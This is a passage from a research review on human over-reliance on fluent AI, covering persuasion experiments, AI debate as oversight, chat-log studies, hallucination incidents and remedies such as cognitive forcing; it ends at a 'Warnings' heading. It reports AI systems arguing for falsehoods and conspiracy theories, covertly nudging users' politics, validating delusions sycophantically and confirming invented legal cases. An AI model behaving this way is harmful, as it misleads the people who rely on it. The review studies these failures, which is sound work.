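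So feedback protected people from an advisor with a bad record but seems to have left them more exposed to one with a good record. The second effect may matter more in practice, because most chatbots are usually right. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in a chatbot starts high and is lost rather than gained, but two of their results suggest that it can also be gained. In Experiment 3, the always-right advisor did much better with feedback than without it. In an exploratory comparison in Experiment 4, the AI's success rose from 74% at the first disagreement to 90% after four right answers.

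In Experiment 3, instead of having a conversation with the chatbot, some students got a one-line hint that named an answer. Only 17% of them switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation, so the chatbot's arguments accounted for much of the switching.

In Experiment 4, the researchers recruited American adults online, gave them either GPT-5 or another participant as an advisor, and analyzed 263 final decisions. Over all five conversations, people ended up agreeing with the AI 83% of the time and with the human 65% of the time. This gap is weaker evidence of trust in AI than it looks, because people may just have found the AI's arguments better. Its messages were about four times as long, and the human advisors were ordinary participants defending whichever answer they had drawn. Participants also weren't told which kind of advisor they had, though nearly everyone who had the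 AI guessed correctly.

People sometimes noticed errors without becoming more cautious. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong advisor's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet most of them followed it in the last conversation. In the early conversations of Experiment 3, students without feedback who disagreed with the advisor came to accept true claims 81% of the time and false ones 48% of the time. Although they resisted about half of the false claims, they were no more careful with the advisor that had made them. People who said they knew a lot about physics, logic or probability were no better at resisting false claims, while those who enjoyed effortful thinking were slightly better.

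All the groups without feedback were psychology undergraduates at one American university. They had all five conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for right answers, so people with money at stake might have been more careful. The chatbot had also been instructed to defend wrong answers. A chatbot that is wrong by accident might be less persuasive, because it hasn't been instructed to defend its answer, or more persuasive, because it generated the answer itself.

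### Where the world answers

Weick expected people to correct a plausible account by acting on it, and Experiments 1 and 3 support this for situations where feedback is quick and clear. A programmer can run a chatbot's fix for a crashing script within seconds, and an electrician who follows a bad wiring suggestion sees that the light stays off. Even then, the result covers only the cases people try, as with the graders in Wen and colleagues' experiment who approved programs that had passed a few easy tests.

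Jones and colleagues point out that feedback elsewhere is often late, hard to interpret or absent. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on her pension may wait twenty years for the result, and the markets will have affected it far more than the advice did. An applicant whose chatbot-written cover letter gets no reply can't tell whether the letter was at fault. A manager who rejects candidates on the basis of an AI summary never finds out how they would have done the job.

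Feedback in the laboratory was also unusually informative, because participants saw the correct answer every time. Marta learned from the dead car only that her account was wrong or incomplete, and she still had to think of the cable herself.

Learning is even slower when errors are rare. Suppose a chatbot is wrong on 5% of questions, and a user finds out whether one answer in ten was right. After 200 answers, she has received about ten wrong ones and discovered one of them, but she has also seen the chatbot proved right 19 times. If she responds as the students in Experiment 3 did, this record will make her more likely to accept the next wrong answer.

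### When true claims persuade better

Even without feedback, people would have some protection if arguments for true claims persuaded them more than arguments for false ones, which researchers call a truth advantage. There is good reason to expect one, because a person defending a falsehood has to invent evidence and may contradict herself. The review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) treats it as one of the most important open questions about persuasive AI. If the advantage is weak, more capable models may be able to make a convincing case for anything.

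Jones and colleagues estimated the advantage of arguing for the truth from 677 conversations in which the AI disagreed with the participant and its record could not distort the comparison. The AI won people over 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. Almost all of this difference came from confident people. The estimated advantage was about 1 percentage point for participants who were 50% sure of their answer and 17 points for those who were 90% sure. Between these two confidence levels, the AI's success rate fell from 82% to 60% among people who started with the right answer, but only from 83% to 77% among those who started with the wrong one.

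People seldom had this protection, because they were at least 90% confident in only 21% of their first answers. Of those confident answers, 45% were wrong. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they are unsure of, where the advantage was close to zero.

A few false answers were hard to defend. When the advisor had to argue that the sourdough starter was half-size on day 5, it conceded in 54% of conversations, presumably because anyone can check the doubling on paper. But it never conceded on 11 of the 30 questions.

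### Debates between two AI systems

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether hearing opposing arguments helps a judge choose the correct answer to questions about science fiction stories. Two copies of a model read the story and argued for different answers over three rounds. A judge who had not read it then chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, 78% after questioning a single advisor that argued for one answer, and 60% with no help.

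Khan and colleagues also made the models more persuasive by generating several drafts of each argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. They measured persuasiveness with ratings like those of chess players, and gave each model one rating for defending right answers (R) and another for defending wrong ones (W). When two copies of the model debate each other, the judge picks the right answer with probability

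1 / (1 + 10^((W − R)/400)).

A model that rates 100 points higher when it defends the truth would therefore win with the truth 64% of the time, and one that rates 200 points higher would win 76% of the time. This rating gap grew as the models became more persuasive, and AI judges became more accurate. With a single advisor, however, more persuasive advisors made the AI judges less accurate. Someone who asks one chatbot for a diagnosis is also relying on a single advisor.

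Software in this experiment marked for the judges which of the debaters' quotations matched the story, so a debater could not pass off an invented quotation as genuine. Chatbot users usually have no such aid. Later experiments without one have found smaller or less consistent benefits from debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarizes earlier findings that judges who see a debate do not reliably do better than judges answering alone when the debaters have no information that the judges lack.

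Their own experiments involved 507 people and used real but little-known developments in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the topic. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% among people who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and fell from 51% to 49% among those who heard from a single advisor. The debate group improved significantly, but it had also started much lower. Each group had roughly 100 people or fewer, so the final gap of 9 points could be due to chance.

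In another condition, people read a debate and then discussed it in small groups. They were right 63% of the time before the discussion and 62% after. Weick's theory suggests that other people will resist a wrong account, but the group members had all read the same debate and had no outside knowledge to contribute.

Debate has also helped people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which they already had strong views. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from one advisor. Accuracy improved most, by 15%, among people who already held mainstream beliefs, so debate was less help to those who most needed correcting. Debate may also become less useful as AI improves. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites research in which debate did better than three other ways of supervising a stronger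 AI, but all four became less successful as that AI got stronger.

### Conversations about conspiracy theories

The most encouraging evidence comes from people who believe conspiracy theories, whom psychologists had long thought almost impossible to argue with. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) followed up their 2024 finding that talking with a chatbot can weaken such beliefs considerably. Each participant described a theory she believed and her reasons, and GPT-4 or a later model responded to those reasons.

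In the first of two new experiments, average belief fell from 80.5 to 69.6 on a 100-point scale. In the second, it fell from 80.5 to 65.9, compared with a drop of 1.4 points among people who talked to the AI about something else. About one in six believers in the first experiment, and almost one in four in the second, ended up thinking their theory was probably false.

To find out why this worked, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time. Belief still fell by 9 to 14 points when they warned people that the AI would try to change their minds, presented the exchange as a debate, told the AI only to inform, or cut its answers to half the length. A single written message reduced belief nearly as much as a conversation. But when they told the AI to persuade without facts or reasoned arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. That version was fluent too, so people were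 evidently responding to evidence, which counts against the idea that they accept whatever is fluent.

The AI in these experiments always argued against the conspiracy theory, so the results cannot show whether it would be equally good at persuading people of a falsehood. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Each participant picked a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the AI argued either for it or against it. Fact-checking software rated 91% of the theories false. The table shows the average change in belief, on the same 100-point scale, for the first three of their four experiments.

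| Model | AI argued for the theory | AI argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Ordinary GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |

Without the instruction to be accurate, the AI was about as good at misleading people as at informing them. Participants also thought its arguments were stronger when it promoted the conspiracy theory. This fits Jones and colleagues' result with science questions, since these participants were also unsure and had little knowledge to help them catch a false claim. The largest changes of mind were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The truth also had a clear advantage in what people said they would post online, perhaps because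 they worry about their reputations.

Telling the AI to be accurate made it about two-thirds less effective at misleading people, partly because it sometimes refused to promote the conspiracy theory. But it could still mislead people with true statements, by selecting suggestive facts, leaving out their context and letting the reader draw the false conclusion. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, where a sentence-by-sentence check would have found few errors, belief in the theory rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment.

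Newer models differed widely in the fourth experiment. When told to promote a theory, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief in it by 23 points, while GPT-5.2 usually did not comply and lowered belief by 14 points. Developers can therefore build models that favor true claims, even if readers have no such preference.

The false beliefs were also easy to reverse. In the first experiment, the researchers told people that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation corrected the false claims. Belief fell by 19 points, to below its starting level. This ground-truth feedback was immediate and specific, and it came from the people running the study. People who use chatbots outside the laboratory don't usually get such feedback.

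### How persuasive AI has become

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in nearly 19,000 written conversations, most of them about British political issues. Relative to a chat about something else, random members of the public moved their partners' opinions by 4.7 points on a 100-point scale, professional canvassers by 6.9, elite competitive debaters by 8.3 and the AI systems by about 13. The debaters had picked the issues themselves and spent about eight hours on paid preparation. After practicing against the AI that had beaten them, they moved opinions by 9.7 points.

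The AI lost its advantage when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, which cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People were hardly any more likely to suspect their partner of lying when more of its claims were false. The researchers did not directly assign different numbers of claims, so the link between claims and persuasiveness is a correlation. But like the conspiracy experiments, it suggests that people respond to what looks like evidence and often can't tell whether it is true.

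When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9. Time may therefore undo much of a single conversation's effect on opinion, but that helps less when someone acts on advice the same day, as Marta did. People also acted the same day in another of the team's experiments, in which AI increased donations to a children's charity by 21 pence out of a £1 bonus, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers.

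People in these experiments had agreed to a conversation in which somebody argued with them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested AI persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and paid 3,160 American voters to use it for everyday purposes. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of a universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation.

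The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single open conversation on the subject moved it by 0.36. In a vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, these effects would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the 1-point estimate is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Four in ten people in the covert group never encountered the argument, although the researchers had added news stories and suggested topics to create openings for it.

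Lack of exposure explains only part of the difference. Velez and colleagues estimated that even people who encountered the argument moved by only 0.068 standard deviations. A passing remark in a conversation about something else is much weaker than a sustained case, and the covert remarks came to about 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also noticed something, as they rated the chatbot slightly more biased than other users did and were less inclined to keep using it.

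### Changing an opinion and supplying a frame

The covert chatbot had to wait for a chance to mention basic income and then argue against a view the user already held, so the 1-point result is not evidence that chatbots rarely mislead people in everyday use. Marta, by contrast, raised the subject of her car herself, wanted an explanation and had none of her own to defend. The four paragraphs she read addressed exactly the question she had asked and didn't contradict her, so she had no reason to suspect bias.

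A frame also differs from an opinion in that it determines which possibilities a person considers. The voters knew what basic income was and rated how much they supported it. Marta had not thought of the cable, so asking her how sure she was that the battery was at fault would have revealed nothing about it. A frame can also influence what a person buys, whom she asks and how she reads a meter. A small change in support for a policy has few such consequences for the person.

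A frame isn't always the more dangerous of the two. A car owner can find out she was wrong when the car breaks down, whereas a voter may never learn whether a basic income would have worked. Someone may also give up an explanation she just got from a chatbot more easily than a political view she has held for years.

The closest evidence on frames comes from people who had no firm view at the start. The unsure students in Experiment 2 adopted the chatbot's answer about nine times out of ten, regardless of its record, and people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory believed it more after hearing mostly accurate claims. But these participants already knew the question and the competing answers. The people who read about the student bus in Kosovo had a harder task, because they had to realize that the mothers were making the decision. Even a precise survey of whether the students liked their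 new guard would not have revealed that.

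## Observations of everyday use and reported errors

Experimenters know which answers are wrong because they planted the mistakes or chose questions with known answers. Outside the laboratory, researchers have to work from chat logs, interviews and the errors that reach a court or a newspaper. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it. All 18 studies in its table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two doubt. Few studies of any kind took place in real settings.

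### Chat logs

Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, analyzed 100,000 English ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. Something went wrong in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign of a problem. One common pattern was the "confidence trap", in which the chatbot is wrong but sounds certain and the user accepts what it says. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), which uses the same categories, lists invented specifics and users building on false premises among the signs of this trap.

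A user who notices an error, such as an invented date, may close the window without complaining. The most common pattern was the "walkaway", in which the user simply left. Most of the conversations consisted of one message and one reply, and in longer ones the share of failures without an overt sign fell to 50%. The log of Marta's conversation would not show whether she bought the battery or decided to call a mechanic.

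The labels are also uncertain. Claude Opus 4.6 assigned them from a list of signals, such as frustration, that it and two other models had tagged, and it did not reread the conversations. Potts and Sudhof chose this method because Opus and GPT-5.4 agreed on 94% of failure labels when they used the list, compared with 86% when they read the conversations. But two models using the same list will naturally agree more often, and they can agree on a wrong label.

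Potts and Sudhof had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and the failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but this was almost inevitable because no user saw the new answers or had a chance to object. The comparison is evidence that models have improved, but it can't show whether today's users notice more mistakes.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a much larger analysis, found far lower rates of a more serious problem, conversations that could distort a user's view of reality. It used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases, in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information, made up 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, for example because they acted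 on it.

Sharma and colleagues think these figures are likely underestimates, since people who act on bad advice may never return to say so. But rates this low are sensitive to false alarms. If the classifier wrongly flagged one ordinary conversation in 2,000, that alone would produce a rate of 0.05%. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which is not precise enough to rule out an error rate that small.

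In these conversations, Claude mostly agreed too readily with what users already believed or gave precise answers about things nobody could know, such as another person's thoughts. It invented facts less often. Many users sought this validation and built on it, so Claude often strengthened an account the user already had, whereas Marta started without one. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that Sharma and colleagues flagged as moderate or severe risks, which supports the worry about training models on users' ratings.

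The two figures differ so much partly because the analyses count different things. Potts and Sudhof included answers that missed what the user wanted, while Sharma and colleagues' severe category covers only extreme cases. Marta's wrong diagnosis would probably count as a failure in Potts and Sudhof's analysis and as a mild or moderate problem in Sharma and colleagues'. Neither figure measures how often people accept wrong accounts.

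### Do users question polished work less?

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) offers closer evidence on how users treat polished output. It covers 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week, 12.3% of which produced an "artifact" such as a document, a program or an interactive tool. Users gave more instructions in these conversations than in the others. For example, they were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal. But they were 5.2 points less likely to point out missing context, 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning.

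This is what one would expect if finished-looking work discouraged questions. Anthropic also offers less worrying explanations, such as that users may run the code or show the draft to a colleague, which the log would not record, or that they may be designing something for which facts matter less. The analysis compared artifacts with ordinary replies but did not compare polished artifacts with rough ones. It also excluded conversations without several exchanges, so it missed people who read one answer and acted on it.

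Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, recorded what people did both inside and outside the chat window. The study took place in a laboratory, but the tasks resembled ordinary use. Seventy-seven people from two universities worked with a version of GPT-4 instructed to give plausible misinformation, while the researchers logged their clicks, scrolling, typing and pasting. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The model's instructions included 11 errors for the summary and 20 for the travel advice, and it defended its mistakes when challenged.

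On the travel task, participants who kept many of the errors typically pasted five or six passages a minute, often whole paragraphs, and left them unedited. Those who kept few errors pasted one to three and sometimes revised them. They also tended to read the task before using the chatbot. One of them wrote of having "a rough outline in my mind".

A smaller group of nine hesitated during the survival task and asked follow-up questions, but still relied heavily on the chatbot. One of them asked, "But there is no air on the moon?" Another participant reported discussing a disagreement with the chatbot until "it convinced me". People who doubt an answer can therefore still check it only with the source that gave it.

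These patterns are better treated as leads than as a test for overreliance. Liu and colleagues searched many possible patterns and say they have too little data to predict who will overrely. They also told participants to use the chatbot, gave them 15 minutes per task and warned that they might reduce the pay of anyone who didn't take part seriously. Under those conditions, pasting a paragraph may have been a sensible way to save time.

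*Plausibility as Failure* found that experienced readers also missed errors in chatbots' answers, but the study was very small. Its three evaluators and two analysts all belonged to the research team. They judged four chatbots' answers to 10 prompts in the first round, 7 in the second and 6 in the third. The third-round prompts asked about things that did not exist. When asked about an invented UNESCO charter on AI education, Gemini correctly answered that none existed but then listed the changes the charter had supposedly made. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction.

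The evaluators tended to reward long answers with many references, and one complained that a clear, complete answer was too brief. The researchers concluded that fluent language makes errors harder to spot. This is a reasonable interpretation of what they saw, but they did not measure fluency or vary it while keeping the content the same. They also changed the questions and rating forms between rounds, and the evaluators were tired.

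### Interviews and surveys

Interviewers can ask people why they accepted an answer, which logs rarely reveal. Hussain and Sveen (2026), in *Collective Sensemaking in Generative AI Contexts*, found that teams try different prompts, look for cues to quality, judge whether an output is plausible, refine it later, and work out together what counts as good enough. This resembles Weick's loop of acting and then revising, with pushback from other people that a private conversation lacks. However, a team can revise a text until everyone agrees with it without making it more accurate.

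In *Technology-mediated Sensemaking*, Perozzo, Jensen and colleagues (2025) studied workers at an IT consultancy. They found that chatbots could reduce ambiguity by turning scattered details into something workers could act on, but could also add ambiguity by suggesting new interpretations. These interpretations may prolong a worker's search for an explanation. The workers' expectations of the chatbot also influenced how they used it.

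Checking also takes more effort for some people than for others. Tang et al. (2025), in *Everyday Uncertainty*, interviewed 20 blind people who use screen readers about AI tools that can make mistakes. A sighted person can compare an AI's description of a photograph with the photograph, but a blind person may have to ask someone else or try a second tool, which might make the same mistake.

Two student theses are based on interviews with professional users. For *Navigating the Trade-offs of Generative AI in Consulting*, Tran interviewed 25 consultants about how they check AI-assisted material and take responsibility for it. Bajramović and Saleh (2026) interviewed seven managers about AI advice and analyzed the answers using Weick's ideas, including plausibility. Sorting interviews into Weick's categories will produce examples of them, so such studies can illustrate his theory but are weak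 evidence that it is true.

Surveys reach more people but depend on the same kind of self-report. Blanchard and colleagues cite a survey of knowledge workers in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey can't show whether people think less because they trust the AI, or trust it because they use it for easy tasks that need little thought.

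Interviews and surveys can show that a practice exists, what people think they are doing and what makes checking difficult. But people cannot report mistakes they never noticed, so these methods cannot measure how often people accept wrong accounts.

### Errors that came to light

Some false AI outputs have passed professional review. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury case in New York, a lawyer used ChatGPT for research, and its output included court decisions that did not exist. When he asked whether one was real, the chatbot's answer was yes. A colleague signed the brief without checking the citations. The airline's lawyers could not find the cases, and in June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

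The lawyer had a doubt, but like the participants who questioned the survival advice, he asked the chatbot about it, although he could easily have searched a legal database. The mistake was discovered because the other side had a reason to look for the cases and a nonexistent case is easy to expose. A subtly wrong summary of a real case might have gone unnoticed for longer.

In October 2025, Fortune reported in *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* that a researcher had found fabricated material in a review of welfare compliance for the Australian government. *Plausibility as Failure* cites this case as an example of people using AI output without proper checks. Deloitte issued a corrected version and agreed to a partial refund, but the government said the recommendations had not changed. The recommendations may have rested on other, sound evidence. The references may also have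 given them little support, in which case the report had looked better researched than it was.

Customers can be misled in the same way. An Air Canada chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, but another page on the airline's website contradicted this. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and held the airline responsible, as Blanchard and colleagues recount. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so it may not have been a language model. His case is better evidence of trust in a company's official channel than of trust in fluent AI.

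Before the November 2026 US midterm elections, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven chatbots on voting logistics. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (2026), 14% of the answers they gave in October were wrong or outdated, including about one in three from Claude, one in four from Copilot and one in ten from ChatGPT. Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface, but the nonprofit said it got similar results on the web version. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers.

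Unlike the court cases, this test has a known total number of answers. It does not measure how many voters asked such questions, checked the answers or missed a deadline because of them. It also does not show how often the same voters would have been wrong if they had relied on memory or asked a friend.

A text can also be correct without its author understanding it. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, now requires a video of an author explaining each submission. Its program committee wrote in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. The conference's public list had 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800 at previous editions. The increase is not a measure of how many authors lack understanding, since AI has also helped people prove new results. But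 the video is a sensible test, because a referee who checks only the proof cannot tell whether the author understands it.

### The missing denominator

Blanchard and colleagues cite a database that had collected 1,434 court cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. That is enough to show that lawyers and others keep filing invented material after years of publicity. The true total depends on what share of these filings come to light. It would be about 2,900 if half do, and about 143,000 if one in a hundred does. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of filings that people prepared with AI, which nobody knows. A rise in reported cases could mean that lawyers check less, that more of them use AI, or that judges have become better at catching invented material.

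Cases in which AI prevents an error leave even less evidence than cases in which it causes one. If a chatbot stops a lawyer from citing an overturned decision, no court hears about it. Potts and Sudhof counted only failures. Sharma and colleagues put conversations in which Claude corrected a misunderstanding in the same category as those in which it simply gave accurate information. A correction can also look just like a mistake in the log. The participant who wrote that "it convinced me" would have been an example of AI helping someone if the chatbot had been right about survival on the moon.

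The balance depends on how often the AI is right when the person is wrong. In an invented example, 1,000 people each have an account of something, and 600 are right. They each ask an AI that is equally accurate whether or not they are right. When only the person or only the AI is right, the person adopts the AI's answer 75% of the time.

| | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|
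| People who were wrong and got a right answer | 360 | 200 |
| People the AI corrected | 270 | 150 |
| People who were right and got a wrong answer | 60 | 300 |
| People the AI misled | 45 | 225 |

The more accurate AI corrects six people for every one it misleads, while the less accurate one misleads more people than it corrects. If a tenth of the misled people complained, the more accurate AI would still produce four or five complaints, and there would be no record of its 270 corrections. The example favors the AI in one respect, because people and models often give the same tempting wrong answer.

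Researchers can observe corrections if people record their own judgment first. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared nearly 40,000 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had a language model that reviewed their notes and warned them about possible errors. Independent physicians who rated the visits found that these clinicians made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without the tool. OpenAI helped conduct the study, and the tool was designed to catch mistakes, unlike an ordinary chatbot. Still, the result is direct evidence that fluent AI can correct professionals during their normal work.

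Laypeople benefited less in an experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, in which 1,298 participants tried to identify medical conditions in ten written scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when tested alone, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. They did no better than people using their usual resources. The clinicians' tool could read a professional's notes and flag a problem without being asked, whereas a layperson has to decide which symptoms to mention and which of the chatbot's suggestions to take seriously, as Marta did with her car.

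A garage could keep a similar record by writing down each customer's chatbot diagnosis before a mechanic looks at the car. The record would still overstate how often chatbots are wrong, because owners who fixed the problem with a new battery, as the chatbot suggested, would never come in.

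## Trials of ways to reduce overreliance

Weick and his colleagues also looked for ways to improve sensemaking. They drew on high-reliability organizations, such as air traffic control centers, aircraft carriers and nuclear power plants, which do dangerous work but have avoided catastrophes. Kaur and colleagues list five habits that researchers have consistently observed in these organizations.

Preoccupation with failure means watching for small failures that could grow. Reluctance to simplify means treating each failure as unique, because a familiar label can stop people from checking the details, as "10:00 fire" may have done at Mann Gulch. Sensitivity to operations means keeping track of how systems are running and how they might interact. Commitment to resilience means training for emergencies and keeping things working when something breaks. Deference to expertise means listening to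 the people closest to the work, whatever their rank. The American major's organization in Afghanistan did the opposite when it discounted the junior officer who had spoken to the governor.

These habits are sensible, but researchers identified them by studying organizations that succeeded. Other organizations may have had the same habits and still had accidents, so studying only the successful ones cannot show how much the habits protected them.

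Kaur and colleagues turned the habits into four design ideas for AI.

| Design idea | What it could look like | Habits behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Seamful design, which leaves complications visible | The system shows a doctor similar cases that had different diagnoses | Reluctance to simplify, sensitivity to operations, resilience |
| Inducing skepticism | The system points out predictions it is unsure of, or asks whether an explanation makes sense | Preoccupation with failure, reluctance to simplify, resilience |
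| Adversarial design | People with different roles review the same output, so that someone is likely to object | Reluctance to simplify, resilience, deference to expertise |
| Continuous monitoring and feedback | Staff at any level can report a failure, and the organization investigates it | Preoccupation with failure, sensitivity to operations, deference to expertise |

They tested none of these, but other researchers have tried remedies that partly resemble them. The group discussions in Carro and colleagues' experiment were a mild form of adversarial design and added nothing to what people had learned from reading a debate. The experiments with ground-truth feedback tested whether people learn from known failures, though only in individuals and within a single session. Most other trials are closest to the remedy of inducing skepticism.

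### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are features that make people think about a question before they accept an answer. Medicine and aviation used them before AI researchers did, for example in checklists and "diagnostic time-outs".

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and suggested replacing a different one in the rest. In the ordinary designs, people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the forcing designs, they had to click to see it, answer on their own first, or wait 30 seconds. The analysis covered 199 people.

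| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Found the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Found the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

With forcing, people were more than three times as likely to find the ingredient that the AI had missed, but they still did much worse than people without AI. Over all the meals, forcing made no significant difference. These averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. Because the AI was right for 75% of the meals, this small loss canceled most of the gain, and people would have scored 75% by accepting every suggestion.

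When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked least and trusted least. A company that chose a design by asking users which one they preferred would therefore tend to pick one that led them to accept more of the AI's mistakes.

Buçinca and colleagues also warn that forcing may mainly help people who enjoy thinking hard. When the AI was wrong, only those people improved significantly on the full task, which included choosing the best replacement (from 2% to 11%). But everyone else gained nearly as much at finding the right ingredient (from 9% to 26%, compared with 8% to 29% for people who enjoy thinking hard).

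In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. Three of the plans had a deliberate flaw, such as a missing step. Before giving feedback, one group answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, another considered what would happen if a key step changed, a third did both and a fourth did neither.

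The questions about assumptions led to the least overreliance, significantly less than the what-if questions but not significantly less than no questions. People rated both kinds of questions together as the most helpful, although this combination did not significantly reduce overreliance either.

The accuracy results contradict each other. In the raw figures, people who had examined the assumptions judged the AI's work most accurately. A statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks reverses the order of all four groups, putting this one last. It also reverses the raw finding that flawless plans were easier to judge than flawed ones. The researchers may have entered right and wrong judgments the wrong way round. If so, the adjusted result would favor the questions about assumptions. But the group asked those questions ended with only 45 people, compared with 60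 in the group without questions, so some people who disliked the questions may have dropped out.

Forcing can also make people more likely to defer to a machine, according to research cited in *Who Does What?* (2026). The paper connects this with "alert fatigue" among physicians, who can become numb to frequent warnings.

### Showing evidence instead of a verdict

A designer can withhold the AI's verdict and offer evidence for and against each possible answer. Miller proposed this approach, called evaluative AI, and based it partly on the data/frame model. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) says the approach aims to help people consider several hypotheses of their own instead of reacting to a machine's recommendation.

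In the experiment reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), a system that showed evidence only to people who asked for it did not significantly improve decisions, and people made little use of it. This is a serious problem for a remedy meant to keep people from stopping too early, because someone who already has a plausible answer has little reason to ask for more evidence. Si and colleagues avoided the problem by showing everyone in one group ChatGPT's arguments for both sides, but those people lost some of the benefit of its correct verdicts.

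Another possibility is to vary the explanation. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) argues that no single form of explanation is enough for every task. The thesis covers highlighted words, written explanations and step-by-step reasoning, and distinguishes between an explanation's faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness. In its user study, also published as *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people were asked to review an AI's verdicts on eight factual claims. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

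For each claim, people could use the AI's verdict or decide that more research was needed. One group read why the AI had reached its verdict, another read what made it more or less certain, and a third saw only the verdict and the AI's certainty as a percentage. Overall, people used 73% of the correct verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones. The type of explanation made no significant difference.

Everyone in this trial could also open two evidence documents, and all but three people did so at least once. People without explanations were more likely to open all the documents (83%, compared with 55% and 57% in the other groups). Explanations therefore seem to have replaced some checking, though without clear harm. Every group had access to the evidence, so the trial cannot show how much it helped.

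Some participants used the evidence to judge credibility as well as to check facts. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and these participants looked for other signs of credibility, such as statistics, though a made-up statistic could have reassured them as much as a real one.

In early sessions, some people concentrated on the evidence and ignored the AI. The researchers then replaced the original question, whether the claim was true, and set a limit of five minutes per claim. These changes made the trial a better test of the explanations, but they may have hidden a simple remedy, giving people the documents and enough time to read them.

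### Warnings

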